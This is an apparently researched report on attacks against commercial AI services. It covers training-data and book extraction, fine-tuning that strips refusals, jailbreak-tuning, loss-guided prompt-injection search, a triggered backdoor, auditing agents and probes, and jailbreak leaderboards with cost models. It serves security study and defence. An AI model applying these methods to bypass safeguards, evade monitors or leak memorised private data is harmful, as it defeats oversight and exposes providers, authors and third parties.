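*Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log-probabilities for Gemini models on Google's Vertex AI cloud service in July 2025. *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a later post by J_Kvt on Google's developer forum, reported that the newer models no longer returned them, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. Someone replied that the removal was intentional for all 3.x models. Google has also limited how often customers could request log-probabilities. A user in another thread, *Get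 logprobs at output token level*, hit a daily cap after three requests.

OpenAI's position is less clear. Its reference page, *Create chat completion*, warns that the available settings differ between models, particularly newer reasoning models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user tested GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.3-codex and 5.4, and each returned the log-probability of its chosen token. Only GPT-5.1 reliably listed several alternatives. The others produced server errors when asked for two or more, although another user later got a request for 20 to work on GPT-5.4. The requests that users posted had reasoning switched off.

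| Models | Log-probabilities | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, up to Fable 5.2 | None | Official documentation |
| Gemini 3.x | None | Forum reply and a user's test |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | A user's test |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, reasoning off | Yes for the chosen token, unreliable for alternatives | Users' tests |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Request for the top 20 accepted | A user's test |
| Open-weight models | All scores, on the user's own hardware | Follows from having the weights |

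The user tests don't cover GPT-6, and several seem to describe bugs, so OpenAI could change this behaviour at any time. If a service returns only the chosen token's score, an attacker attempting a jailbreak can see how confident the model is in its refusal, but can't directly track the score of an opening that agrees to the request.

Whether a hosting company returns log-probabilities matters little for open-weight models, because an attacker can download the model and compute them privately. The host's settings matter more when it serves a customer's private fine-tuned version.

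A service can still expose other numerical information after it removes log-probabilities. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies of commercial model services, lists embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and response times among the things an ordinary caller can observe. It also found that researchers test defences on live services less than half as often as they test attacks, so there is much less evidence about how well such restrictions work in practice.

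### Getting training data out through plain text

Language models memorise some passages of their training text well enough to repeat them. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, recovered hundreds of exact passages from GPT-2 by querying it. Each passage appeared in only one document in the training data, so a model can memorise text that isn't famous or widely copied. Larger models leaked more than smaller ones.

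Chat models are harder to attack this way because their later training teaches them to answer questions instead of continuing a text. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), researchers got around this by asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word endlessly. After several hundred repetitions, the model usually began producing other text, most of it nonsense but a small part copied directly from the training data. According to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), ChatGPT produced training data 150 times more often under this attack than in normal use.

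OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so the researchers checked the output against a large collection of text that OpenAI had probably used. They counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens, or about 38 words. A match that long is very unlikely to be accidental, so it is good evidence of memorisation.

The method extracts little training data from some later models. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) cites a test in which Gemini 1.5 Pro stopped repeating the word and produced other text in 44% of 3,750 answers, but only 0.35% of the tokens in that text were exact training data. The paper also describes a way to trigger this behavior in Gemini 2.5 Flash, while GPT-5-mini kept repeating the word. It includes no attempt to extract data and describes the attack as too expensive to be worthwhile.

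### Recovering whole books

Researchers extract much more text when they target a particular work. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, a short excerpt from *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and recovered nearly all of the book. They used beam search, which keeps several possible continuations and follows the most probable ones. Beam search requires control over how the model picks its words, which commercial services don't give.

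Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to extract books from four commercial models through their APIs, without log-probabilities. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue the text exactly. If it did, they kept asking for more until the model refused or reached the end, or the query budget ran out. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied without a jailbreak. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, the team first had to use a jailbreak called Best-of-N, which sends many randomly altered versions of a request until the model complies with one.

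These are the results of the best run on each model for the first Harry Potter book:

| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage (words) | Cost of the continuation stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

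The team used different settings for each model, so the table doesn't rank the models by how much they leak. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but it may still have memorised the rest. It also sometimes accepted a request that it had refused earlier.

The way they measured recovery was strict. A program looked for passages that matched the real book word for word and in the right order. It joined passages separated by no more than two words and discarded anything under 20 words. Then it joined passages across gaps of up to ten words and discarded anything under 100. If *m* is the number of matching words left and |*B*| is the length of the book, the share recovered is

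*m* / |*B*|

Text that only imitated the plot or style did not count towards the score. GPT-4.1 scored zero on *A Game of Thrones*, although it wrote scenes with the right characters and events. The team also tested a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and none of the models could continue even its opening.

A low percentage can still be a lot of text. The 4.0% extracted from GPT-4.1 was about 3,200 words, and the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* extracted from Grok 3 was about 3,700.

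The headline figures are not typical, though. The team mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised heavily, and most attempts still recovered 10% or less. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced nearly complete books, and two of the four, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, are out of copyright in the United States.

The models also had safeguards against this. Gemini's API sometimes cut off its answers with a notice about reciting copyrighted material, and Claude sometimes refused to write long passages. The team got past both by changing the settings and requests it used. It reported the method to the four companies in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. The method still worked on some of the systems when that period ended.

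Nobody could repeat the experiment exactly on current Claude models, because the team set the temperature to 0 and Anthropic says its recent models return an error for any value below 1. At 0, a model picks its most likely token almost every time, so a higher temperature makes it somewhat harder to extract text word for word. But at any ordinary temperature, a model still gives very high probabilities to the tokens of a passage it has memorised well, and an attacker could try again. The attack therefore remains plausible on a developer API, and perhaps in a chat window, wherever the provider's filters don't catch it.

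### Comparing the harms

Parameter extraction mostly threatens the company that owns the model. A rival who learns a model's width gets a clue about its design but, as Finlayson and colleagues point out, can't use it to improve their own model. Stealing all the weights would be far more serious, but no published attack comes close to doing that through queries.

Training-data extraction can harm people who have no connection to the service. For books, the direct loss to authors is probably small, because few people would pay $120 and send hundreds of queries to get an imperfect copy of a novel. The legal consequences could be much larger. According to Ahmed and colleagues, two US courts found that training on books can be fair use, and both noted that the plaintiffs lacked convincing evidence that the models could reproduce their works. Experiments like theirs could supply that evidence.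 In a case brought by GEMA, a German court ruled against OpenAI, finding that both the output and the memorised text inside a model can be infringing copies. That ruling was under appeal when the study came out.

Privacy may be the more serious problem, because a single leaked address or medical detail can do harm and can't be made private again. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, 2024), which included personal information in its tests, found that an attacker who combines different prompts, model sizes and saved versions can extract up to twice as much training data as one who uses a single method. Removing duplicates from the training data didn't prevent this increase. Commercial providers rarely offer saved versions from the middle of training, but customers can often query several sizes and generations of the same model family.

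Privacy attacks are harder to verify than the book experiments. Ahmed and colleagues could compare the output with the real books, but someone looking for a stranger's phone number usually has nothing to check the result against. A number the model made up looks just like one it memorised.

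## Experiments on fine-tuning services

A fine-tuning service lets customers change a closed model without getting a copy of its weights. The customer builds a set of example prompts and answers, uploads it, starts a training job and evaluates the result, as OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* explains. The provider runs the training on its own machines and can check both the data and the trained model. Microsoft, for example, scans the uploaded examples and fails the job if they contain harmful content above a set severity. After training, it tests the new model for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it.

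The provider of a fine-tuning service can refuse the data, add its own training examples, reject the finished model, screen every request to it or switch it off. Someone who fine-tunes downloaded weights faces none of these checks. Researchers nevertheless used such services between 2023 and 2025 to remove most of the refusals from several leading commercial models, at costs from 20 cents to about $245.

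### The first attacks

OpenAI launched self-serve fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023. By October, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) had shown that ten training examples were enough to undo most of the model's refusals. Each example paired a harmful instruction with an answer that complied, and the training cost less than $0.20. The researchers tested the tuned model on 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of prohibited use. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

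In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-4 to answer harmful requests, as part of a red-teaming project with OpenAI. They used 340 examples with answers from a weaker model that didn't refuse, so an attacker doesn't need a strong uncensored model. They put the total cost at under $245, more than half of it for writing prompts. Human evaluators judged the answers to 59 test prompts and counted partly harmful answers as successes.

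| Model | Training examples | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 harmful | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 harmful | 1.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca, a set of harmless instructions | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4 | 340 harmful | 6.8% | 94.9% |

GPT-4 lost very little ability during fine-tuning. Its score on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 82.0% to 81.3%. Zhan and colleagues also wrote 16 harder requests, and the tuned model answered 10 of them directly and the other 6 after some preparatory conversation.

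The Alpaca result matters for customers who mean no harm. *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023) reports a much larger effect on GPT-4. OpenAI's filter blocked the study's harmful training sets but let harmless ones through, and training on those raised the model's average harmfulness score from 1.07 to 4.6 out of 5. A filter that looks for harmful examples can't prevent this, because the harmless sets don't contain any.

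OpenAI began filtering some harmful prompts after Zhan and colleagues reported their results, but the researchers' training set still passed when they published. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2025 OpenAI's fine-tuning service had improved enough to stop the earliest attacks, including the one by Qi and colleagues.

### Jailbreak-tuning

Murphy and colleagues, mostly at the non-profit FAR.AI, then found an attack that worked, called jailbreak-tuning. The attacker adds a jailbreak prompt to the harmful training examples and uses the same prompt when questioning the tuned model. The most effective prompts set the model's training to be helpful against its training to refuse.

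The team tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, their "mini" versions, three Gemini models and Claude 3 Haiku, and ran a smaller set of experiments on GPT-4. Most fine-tuning jobs used 100 harmful examples, about 2% of the training set. On the closed models, a job cost $50 on average and took between 1.5 and 4 hours. OpenAI and Amazon, which hosted Claude, screened the training data, but Google's Vertex AI did not.

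The researchers scored answers to 60 harmful prompts with StrongREJECT, the 0-to-1 measure that TamperBench also uses. The strongest kind of jailbreak-tuning reached 0.8 or more. Fine-tuning on plain harmful examples raised GPT-4o's score to only about 0.35. Several well-known jailbreak prompts, used without fine-tuning, scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the other models. FAR.AI's newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) reports scores near the maximum for GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the open-weight DeepSeek-R1.

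In TamperBench, where attackers had the weights, jailbreak-tuning was barely better than plain fine-tuning. It probably helps much more on fine-tuning services because they screen the training data. Murphy and colleagues varied the amount of harmful data and training on two small open models. With a lot of both, every attack worked about equally well, and with very little, none worked. Jailbreak-tuning had its advantage between these extremes, and a filter that limits how much harmful data gets through keeps the attacker in that range.

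Murphy and colleagues call the unrestricted version of a tunable model its "evil twin" and describe it as equally capable. Their evidence is a sample of 570 MMLU questions, on which three of the four OpenAI models kept their scores and GPT-4.1 mini scored somewhat lower. StrongREJECT doesn't check whether an answer is correct. Tuning on 100 examples probably doesn't erase much of what a model knows, but the study doesn't measure how much real help the tuned models could give a criminal.

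The experiments show that the training jobs passed and that the tuned models answered, but not that an attacker would have gone unnoticed for long. A provider could still find the harmful requests in its logs and close the account.

### Using the training loss to search for attacks

A fine-tuning service can help an attacker, even one who doesn't need the tuned model. Services report the training loss so that developers can see whether training is working. This is roughly the loss *L* that gradient searches on open models minimise, so it falls as the desired answer becomes more probable. If the attacker chooses settings under which training hardly changes the weights, the reported loss describes the original model. The attacker can then recover much of the information that providers removed when they stopped returning log-probabilities.

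*Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) used the losses reported by a fine-tuning service to develop prompt injection attacks on Google's Gemini models. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in outside material, such as a web page or email, and a model that reads the material follows them instead of its user's request. The team took 40 such instructions from a public benchmark and surrounded each with 40 extra tokens, chosen using the reported losses. As a control, they ran the same search with random numbers in place of the losses.

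| Model | Original instructions | Search with random numbers | Search guided by the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 61.3% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 43.8% | 65.3% |

The percentages are success rates averaged over the 40 instructions, using the best version found for each. The loss accounts for about 21 percentage points on each model, a little over half of the total gain. The rest came from trying many variants and keeping the best. When the researchers tried the strings built on 1.5 Flash on Gemini 2.0 Flash, the loss-guided ones worked 89.0% of the time and the random ones 85.5%, so the loss made little difference there.

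The attack was cheap but slow. Google charged nothing for fine-tuning at the time, and all the attacks together cost less than $10. Each instruction required 90 training jobs, which took about 15 hours on 1.0 Pro and 60 hours on 1.5 Flash.

Google changed the service in April 2025, after the team reported the problem in November 2024. It set a minimum learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, and made each reported loss cover at least four examples. OpenAI had started enforcing a minimum learning rate around January 2025, before the team sent it any report. Labunets and colleagues argue that such limits hurt honest developers, who need control over their training. That seems right for the rule about four examples. But the attack used learning rates too small for training to achieve anything, so banning them should affect honest developers very little.

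### Screening the training data

Attackers can build training sets in which every example looks harmless to a screening tool, and Li and colleagues describe one such attack that got past four layers of defence on GPT-4. Screening still helps against cruder attempts, but its effectiveness depends heavily on the tool. Qi and colleagues gave 100 openly harmful examples to OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flagged 17% of the instructions and 21% of the answers. GPT-4, acting as a judge, gave all 100 the highest harmfulness score. A weak filter therefore caused much of the early failure.

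Forcing attackers to dilute their harmful data also helps defenders. Vertex AI had no filter, so Murphy and colleagues could compare their usual mixture, in which 2% of the examples were harmful, with training on harmful examples alone. Training on harmful examples alone made Gemini 1.5 Flash about 50 points more harmful than the mixture did. The difference was only 10 to 20 points on Gemini 2.0 Flash, because the diluted attack already worked well.

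Better screening for harmful content doesn't stop harmless data from weakening a model's refusals. *DataShield* (2026) reports that standard filters miss the examples that cause this. Screening can also block honest customers. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, developers complain of "unsafe training file" errors on data that one of them describes as clean. The complaints don't show how often this happens.

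Providers can also mix in their own training examples of the model refusing harmful requests. When Qi and colleagues added 100 of these to 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful answers fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original model's 1.8%. Other methods prepare the model in advance or constrain its training. *Safety Anchor* (2026) found that some of these fail by the fifth pass through the attacker's data, while its own method still worked after 50 passes.

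### Testing the tuned model

A provider can test a model after training and refuse to deploy it if it gives harmful answers. Testing it only on the customer's task isn't enough, as *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) points out, because a model can do that task well after losing its refusals. Standard safety tests can also miss harmful behavior. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 to give harmful answers only when a prompt contained a secret trigger. It gave them to 4.2% of ordinary test prompts and 63.3% of prompts with the trigger.

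*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tried to catch such models with an AI agent. The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, could read the training data, question the model before and after tuning, and design its own tests from what it found. It then gave each fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers ran 20 audits on each of eight attacks and five harmless fine-tunes. The training data for all eight attacks had passed basic content moderation.

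The agent caught 56.2% of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1% when it had every tool available, and 19.4% when it had only a standard harmfulness test. Results varied a good deal between single audits, so the team also had another agent review ten audits of the same job. When the audits used only the training data and questions to the models, this combined review caught 49.4% of the attacks with no false alarms, while a single audit with the same tools caught 5.6%.

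These false-alarm rates are uncertain, because the single-audit rates come from 100 audits of just five harmless models. Some of the alarms were partly justified. A model tuned on text in Kashmiri, for example, sometimes stopped refusing harmful requests, though its answers weren't much use.

Even a 1% false-positive rate would be a problem for a large service. OpenAI has said that thousands of organisations trained hundreds of thousands of models with its tools. If customers submitted 100,000 jobs and 100 of them were attacks, the agent would flag about 56 attacks and 999 honest jobs, so about 19 in every 20 flags would be wrong. A provider would need people, or a better test, to review the flagged jobs, and would still miss the other 44 attacks.

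Changes in these tests already affect developers. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reports that OpenAI rejected a tuned GPT-4.1 mini, although a model tuned with the same data and settings had passed before. According to a reply, OpenAI had since released an update to prevent this.

### Monitoring the tuned model in use

Because the tuned model stays on the provider's servers, the provider can keep checking it after deployment. OpenAI says in *Safety checks* that it runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models. Some of the best evidence on this kind of monitoring comes from *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025), which covers models that an attacker has trained to answer harmful requests written in cipher.

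The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on seven codes and several harmless tasks, then compared four ways of spotting harmful requests. These included a probe that reads the model's internal activations and a separate Claude model instructed to watch for coded messages. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the datasets.

| Check | Harmful coded requests detected | Accuracy on models tuned for harmless tasks |
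|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0% to 0.2% | 65.9% to 99.8% |
| Separate Claude model | 45.8% to 100% | 83.0% to 99.7% |
| The tuned model judging the request itself | 87.4% to 99.9% | 86.0% to 99.9% |
| Probe | 96.8% to 100% | 99.6% to 100% |

The last column isn't a false-alarm rate, because those tests included harmful prompts as well as ordinary ones. The paper describes the probe's false-alarm rates as "low to moderate".

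The probe did well on three codes that weren't in its training data, including one of an unfamiliar type. But it had to be trained on some coded examples, and a probe trained only on plain text did badly on unfamiliar codes. Using the probe also adds very little computation.

The main doubt is whether the probe would catch attackers who know about it. The probe reads a model that the attacker has helped to train, so the attacker may be able to choose training data that hides the signals the probe relies on. The paper didn't test this. A customer's training data can't change a separate classifier, but the Claude model missed more than half of the requests in one code. Using both the probe and a classifier would make sense, because an attacker would have to fool them at the same time.

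### What customers can still tune

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. It shut out new users on May 7, 2026. Since July 2, organisations that haven't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can't start new training jobs. Training ends for everyone else on January 6, 2027. On January 14, OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions, along with all models customers have fine-tuned from them. It says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep a retired model running.

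Neither OpenAI's published timetable nor the part of its email to customers that a user quotes in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* gives a reason for ending the service. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, reports that the company cited advanced models that make fine-tuning less necessary. Users in another thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, suggest a shortage of computing power, but they are guessing. None of these accounts gives safety as the reason, so there is no good basis for treating the withdrawal as a response to the attacks.

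The models that OpenAI let customers fine-tune in June 2026 were already old. Its guide listed only GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions for ordinary fine-tuning. The company also offered reinforcement fine-tuning for its reasoning model o4-mini. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds new fine-tuning options for o4-mini and GPT-4.1* says that only verified organisations could use reinforcement fine-tuning.

Other providers' offers vary:

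- **Google.** Google Cloud documents fine-tuning for Gemini models. The newest Gemini model in FAR.AI's jailbreak-tuning results is 2.5 Flash, from 2025.
- **Microsoft.** Current customers can keep training two 2024 models under the extension described earlier.
- **Amazon.** Customers could tune Claude 3 Haiku when Murphy and colleagues tested it in 2025. That result doesn't establish whether Amazon still offers it, or offers anything newer.
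- **Specialist hosts.** A company that tunes open-weight models for its customers can screen their data, but an attacker it turns away can download the same weights and train them elsewhere.

### Was the risk understated?

The "black-box" label in the NIST taxonomy covers both customers who can retrain a model and those who can only query it. In mid-2025, an ordinary customer could remove the refusals from GPT-4.1, then only a few months old, by fine-tuning it. Murphy and colleagues report that this took ten minutes of an engineer's time and less than an hour in total.

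OpenAI's withdrawal closes the route that researchers studied most, but that route had already become much less useful to attackers. By December 2026, GPT-4.1 was about 20 months old. An attacker who wants a capable model without refusals would probably do better to edit a recent open-weight model, without a provider monitoring the work.

Google's Vertex AI is now the more important service to test, because it offers tuning on a major developer's closed models and wasn't screening training data in 2025. The risk would also return if any provider opened fine-tuning on a current frontier model. The best published audit misses more than 40% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, so such a provider would have to rely heavily on vetting customers and monitoring how they use the tuned model.

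## Adversarial tests through chat and text interfaces

Text-only attacks need the least access, so more people can try them than any other kind. In 2026 they still worked cheaply on some leading models, while other models withstood a large standard set of them. The results depend on whether testers used a public chat window or a developer API, how many attempts they made and what they counted as a success.

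### What people get from a public chat window

In late 2025, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used accounts posing as 13-year-old boys to test whether ten popular chatbots would help plan violent attacks. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes 18 scenarios, including school shootings and political assassinations. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their answers. Perplexity helped in all of its answers and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude discouraged the user in 76%.

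That study measured how readily chatbots help an ordinary user more than how well they resist a skilled one. Some of the help was also minor, such as the high school campus maps ChatGPT supplied, which may well be available elsewhere.

*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes four covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The tests covered two scenarios and were closer to jailbreaks. The chatbots first refused, then gave the testers information that the GAO judged viable for planning attacks. Brinsa argues that these safeguards rely on what the attacker writes, such as a stated purpose. Four tests are too few to rank the chatbots, but they suggest that a determined person doesn't always need an API.

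### What a developer API adds

Controlling the system prompt helps an attacker because models usually give more weight to the system prompt than to a user's message. An API user can also invent earlier turns in which the model seems to have already complied. Some services let developers choose how much the model reasons before it answers.

Cisco, the networking company, tested 15 closed models in 2026 and found that switching on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks by about 45 percentage points. A person using a finished app may not know which reasoning setting its developer chose.

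Cisco also compared attacks made in a single message with attacks made over a longer conversation. Single-turn attacks succeeded 2.2% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, and multi-turn attacks 11.2%. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 2.7% and 24.7%. Multi-turn success rates were more than 54 percentage points higher than single-turn rates for Gemini 3 Pro, but lower for three Amazon models. Testing with only one kind of attack can therefore give a very inaccurate estimate of a model's vulnerability.

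Prefilling, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's answer, was once among the most effective API attacks. It is no longer possible on Claude Fable 5.1, but anyone running an open-weight model can still use it. Attackers can instead invent earlier turns of the conversation, but this is less effective because the model still generates the first words of its new answer. The largest recent comparison of closed models doesn't list prefilling among its methods, so the weaknesses it found in Gemini and Grok don't depend on prefilling.

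### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues made that comparison for FAR.AI in June and July 2026. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and rewrote many of them because providers tend to block exact copies of public prompts. Twenty-three techniques embed the harmful request, for example in a story or an unfinished document. Another 21 add something to the attack, such as a persona or a false claim of authority. The rest disguise the text (17) or send a fixed follow-up message (6).

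These techniques combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. The team tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together. The targets were 72 requests for help in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber attacks.

To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it worked on fewer than half. The remaining combinations had to work on at least half of 24 new requests, and then on at least 75% of all 72. A combination that passed the last test counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

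| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000, if one exists |

Each jailbreak in this table was universal in at least one domain. On Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations met that standard, compared with 6% of the random ones. The older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also had no universal jailbreaks.

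FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, says $58 is enough to get harmful information from Grok "across every domain we tested". The technical report doesn't support that, because it found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology, even among the expert's combinations.

Biology may have been harder to jailbreak because of filtering. Timm and colleagues also sent the harmful requests without any jailbreak and recorded how many the service blocked before the model answered. The next table compares the block rates for the more technical half of these requests with the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak in each domain. These costs come from a more elaborate calculation than the one behind the $58 and $278 figures above.

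| Domain | Gemini 3.1 Pro: blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro: cost | Grok 4.5: blocked | Grok 4.5: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 2.8% | $307 | 38.9% | $102 |
| Biological | 97.2% | Over $14,200 | 80.6% | Over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 0% | $393 | 2.8% | $136 |
| Explosives | 0% | $316 | 0% | $164 |
| Cyber | 0% | $581 | 0% | $206 |

Biology was the only domain in which both services blocked most requests, and the only one in which random search found nothing. Fable 5's service blocked 100% of the requests in every domain. Defences other than early blocking can also work. GPT-5.6 Sol's service blocked only 2.8% of these chemical requests, but the model still had no universal jailbreak, so its trained refusals or later checks must have stopped the rest.

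Timm and colleagues sent all their attacks through APIs, so it is less clear which of the successful ones would work in a public chat window. They describe each attack as a single user message, sometimes with follow-ups, but their techniques also include personas in the system prompt and invented earlier turns. A chat user could paste in the user messages but could not exactly reproduce the system prompts or invented turns.

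These results also go out of date quickly. The July result may no longer describe Grok well, because a later model, Grok 4.7 High, ranks third on the *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, which the security company F5 produces using a different test.

### How FAR.AI estimated the cost

The $58 figure is the team's spending on Grok in the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one, though, and many of the 63 may be slight variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also modelled an attacker who tries candidates one at a time, tests each on 8 requests, and gives a full test of 103 requests only to those that pass. They chose 103 as enough to tell an attack that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. In slightly simplified notation, the expected cost is

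cost = *c* × [8 + *s*(103 − 8)] × (*N* / *W*) × *D*

Here *c* is the average price of a query and *s* is the average chance that a candidate passes the first test. *N* is the number of candidates, and *W* is the number expected to pass both tests. *D* is at least 1 and rises when the successful candidates are near-copies of each other.

Suppose a query costs 5 cents, one in 10 candidates passes the first test and one in 50 passes both. On average, the attacker then needs 17.5 queries per candidate and 50 candidates, or 875 queries in total, which cost about $44. If near-copies double the number of queries, the cost is about $88.

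When no candidate succeeds, *W* is close to zero and the formula gives no useful answer. The team then used a standard statistical rule, which says that if 1,000 random tries produce no success, the true success rate is below about 3 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. Putting that rate into the calculation gives the floor of about $14,200.

The floor is the same for every model and domain where no attack succeeded, so it can't show whether Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also applies only to a random search with FAR.AI's techniques, and someone with a better method might spend far less.

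The other dollar figures also depend heavily on the attacker's method. If the attacker skips the eight-request test and runs the full test on every candidate, the cost for Gemini rises from $307–$581 to $1,900–$6,200, depending on the domain. The order of the models stayed the same under every setting the team tried. All the estimates include API charges but leave out the work of building the toolkit, the attacker's time and the cost of replacing banned accounts.

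Grading errors probably made the vulnerable models look safer than they were. A program graded the answers, and the team checked its grades against human judgements of 600 answers. The program wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes, but it missed 23.6% of real successes overall and a third of those in biology. If those misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold.

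They can't have been spread quite that evenly, because ten of the expert's combinations passed in biology on the older Grok 4.3. Still, the lack of universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini is weaker evidence than it looks. The zeros for Claude and GPT seem more reliable, because people read 100 randomly chosen attack results each for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and the final review found no real jailbreaks.

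### Attackers who learn from refusals

FAR.AI fixed all its attacks in advance, whereas a real attacker can read a refusal, change the prompt and try again. Timm and colleagues left out such adaptive attacks because each one needs its own resource-intensive search against the target. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that they deliberately did not make the test as hard as possible.

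Some models are vulnerable to attacks that haven't been adapted to them. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that low-skill attackers got past the built-in safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, 98% to 100% of the time. One public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor worked unchanged.

Attackers have an advantage against better-defended models because the developer must release a defence first, and attackers can then design an attack specifically to get around it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks of this kind bypass defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections. Stopping a fixed list of known attacks is therefore an easy test for a defence to pass.

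*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 Models* (Franco, June 2026) tested two of the models that FAR.AI couldn't break, and concluded that even the best-tested models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". The two results can both be right, because a model that withstands 1,500 fixed combinations may still fail against an attacker who keeps adjusting. Anthropic could also have changed its classifiers in the month or so between the studies.

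*Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) tested more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models, using attacks that imitate human red-teamers. More capable models were better attackers, but success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. This may limit people who have only a small open model to write their prompts, but it wouldn't limit those who can use a strong model or are skilled enough to write the prompts themselves.

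Skilled people can still jailbreak models, but they need more time than they used to. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk for the UK AI Security Institute, reported that the institute had jailbroken every model it tested. For some models, the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 5 hours, while those for other harmful content took 10 minutes.

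Davies attributes the improvement to the effort that companies put into safeguards. In data from a contest with Gray Swan, a model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. Davies says the institute has not yet seen evidence that the main cause of progress is smarter models understanding the situation well enough to stop giving harmful answers, which Davies recalls people once expected to happen.

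Government testers sometimes have access that a criminal lacks. In 2025, according to CyberScoop, OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards, models without guardrails and access to its internal monitoring models. Anthropic gave US and UK testers access to its classifier system. An outsider without such access might need longer than the institute's testers did.

Anthropic has also paid outsiders to attack its Constitutional Classifiers, safety classifiers trained on examples generated from written rules about what to allow. It reported in early 2025 that 183 people had spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype. None found a single jailbreak that got answers to all ten forbidden questions, but the prototype refused too many harmless questions to be practical.

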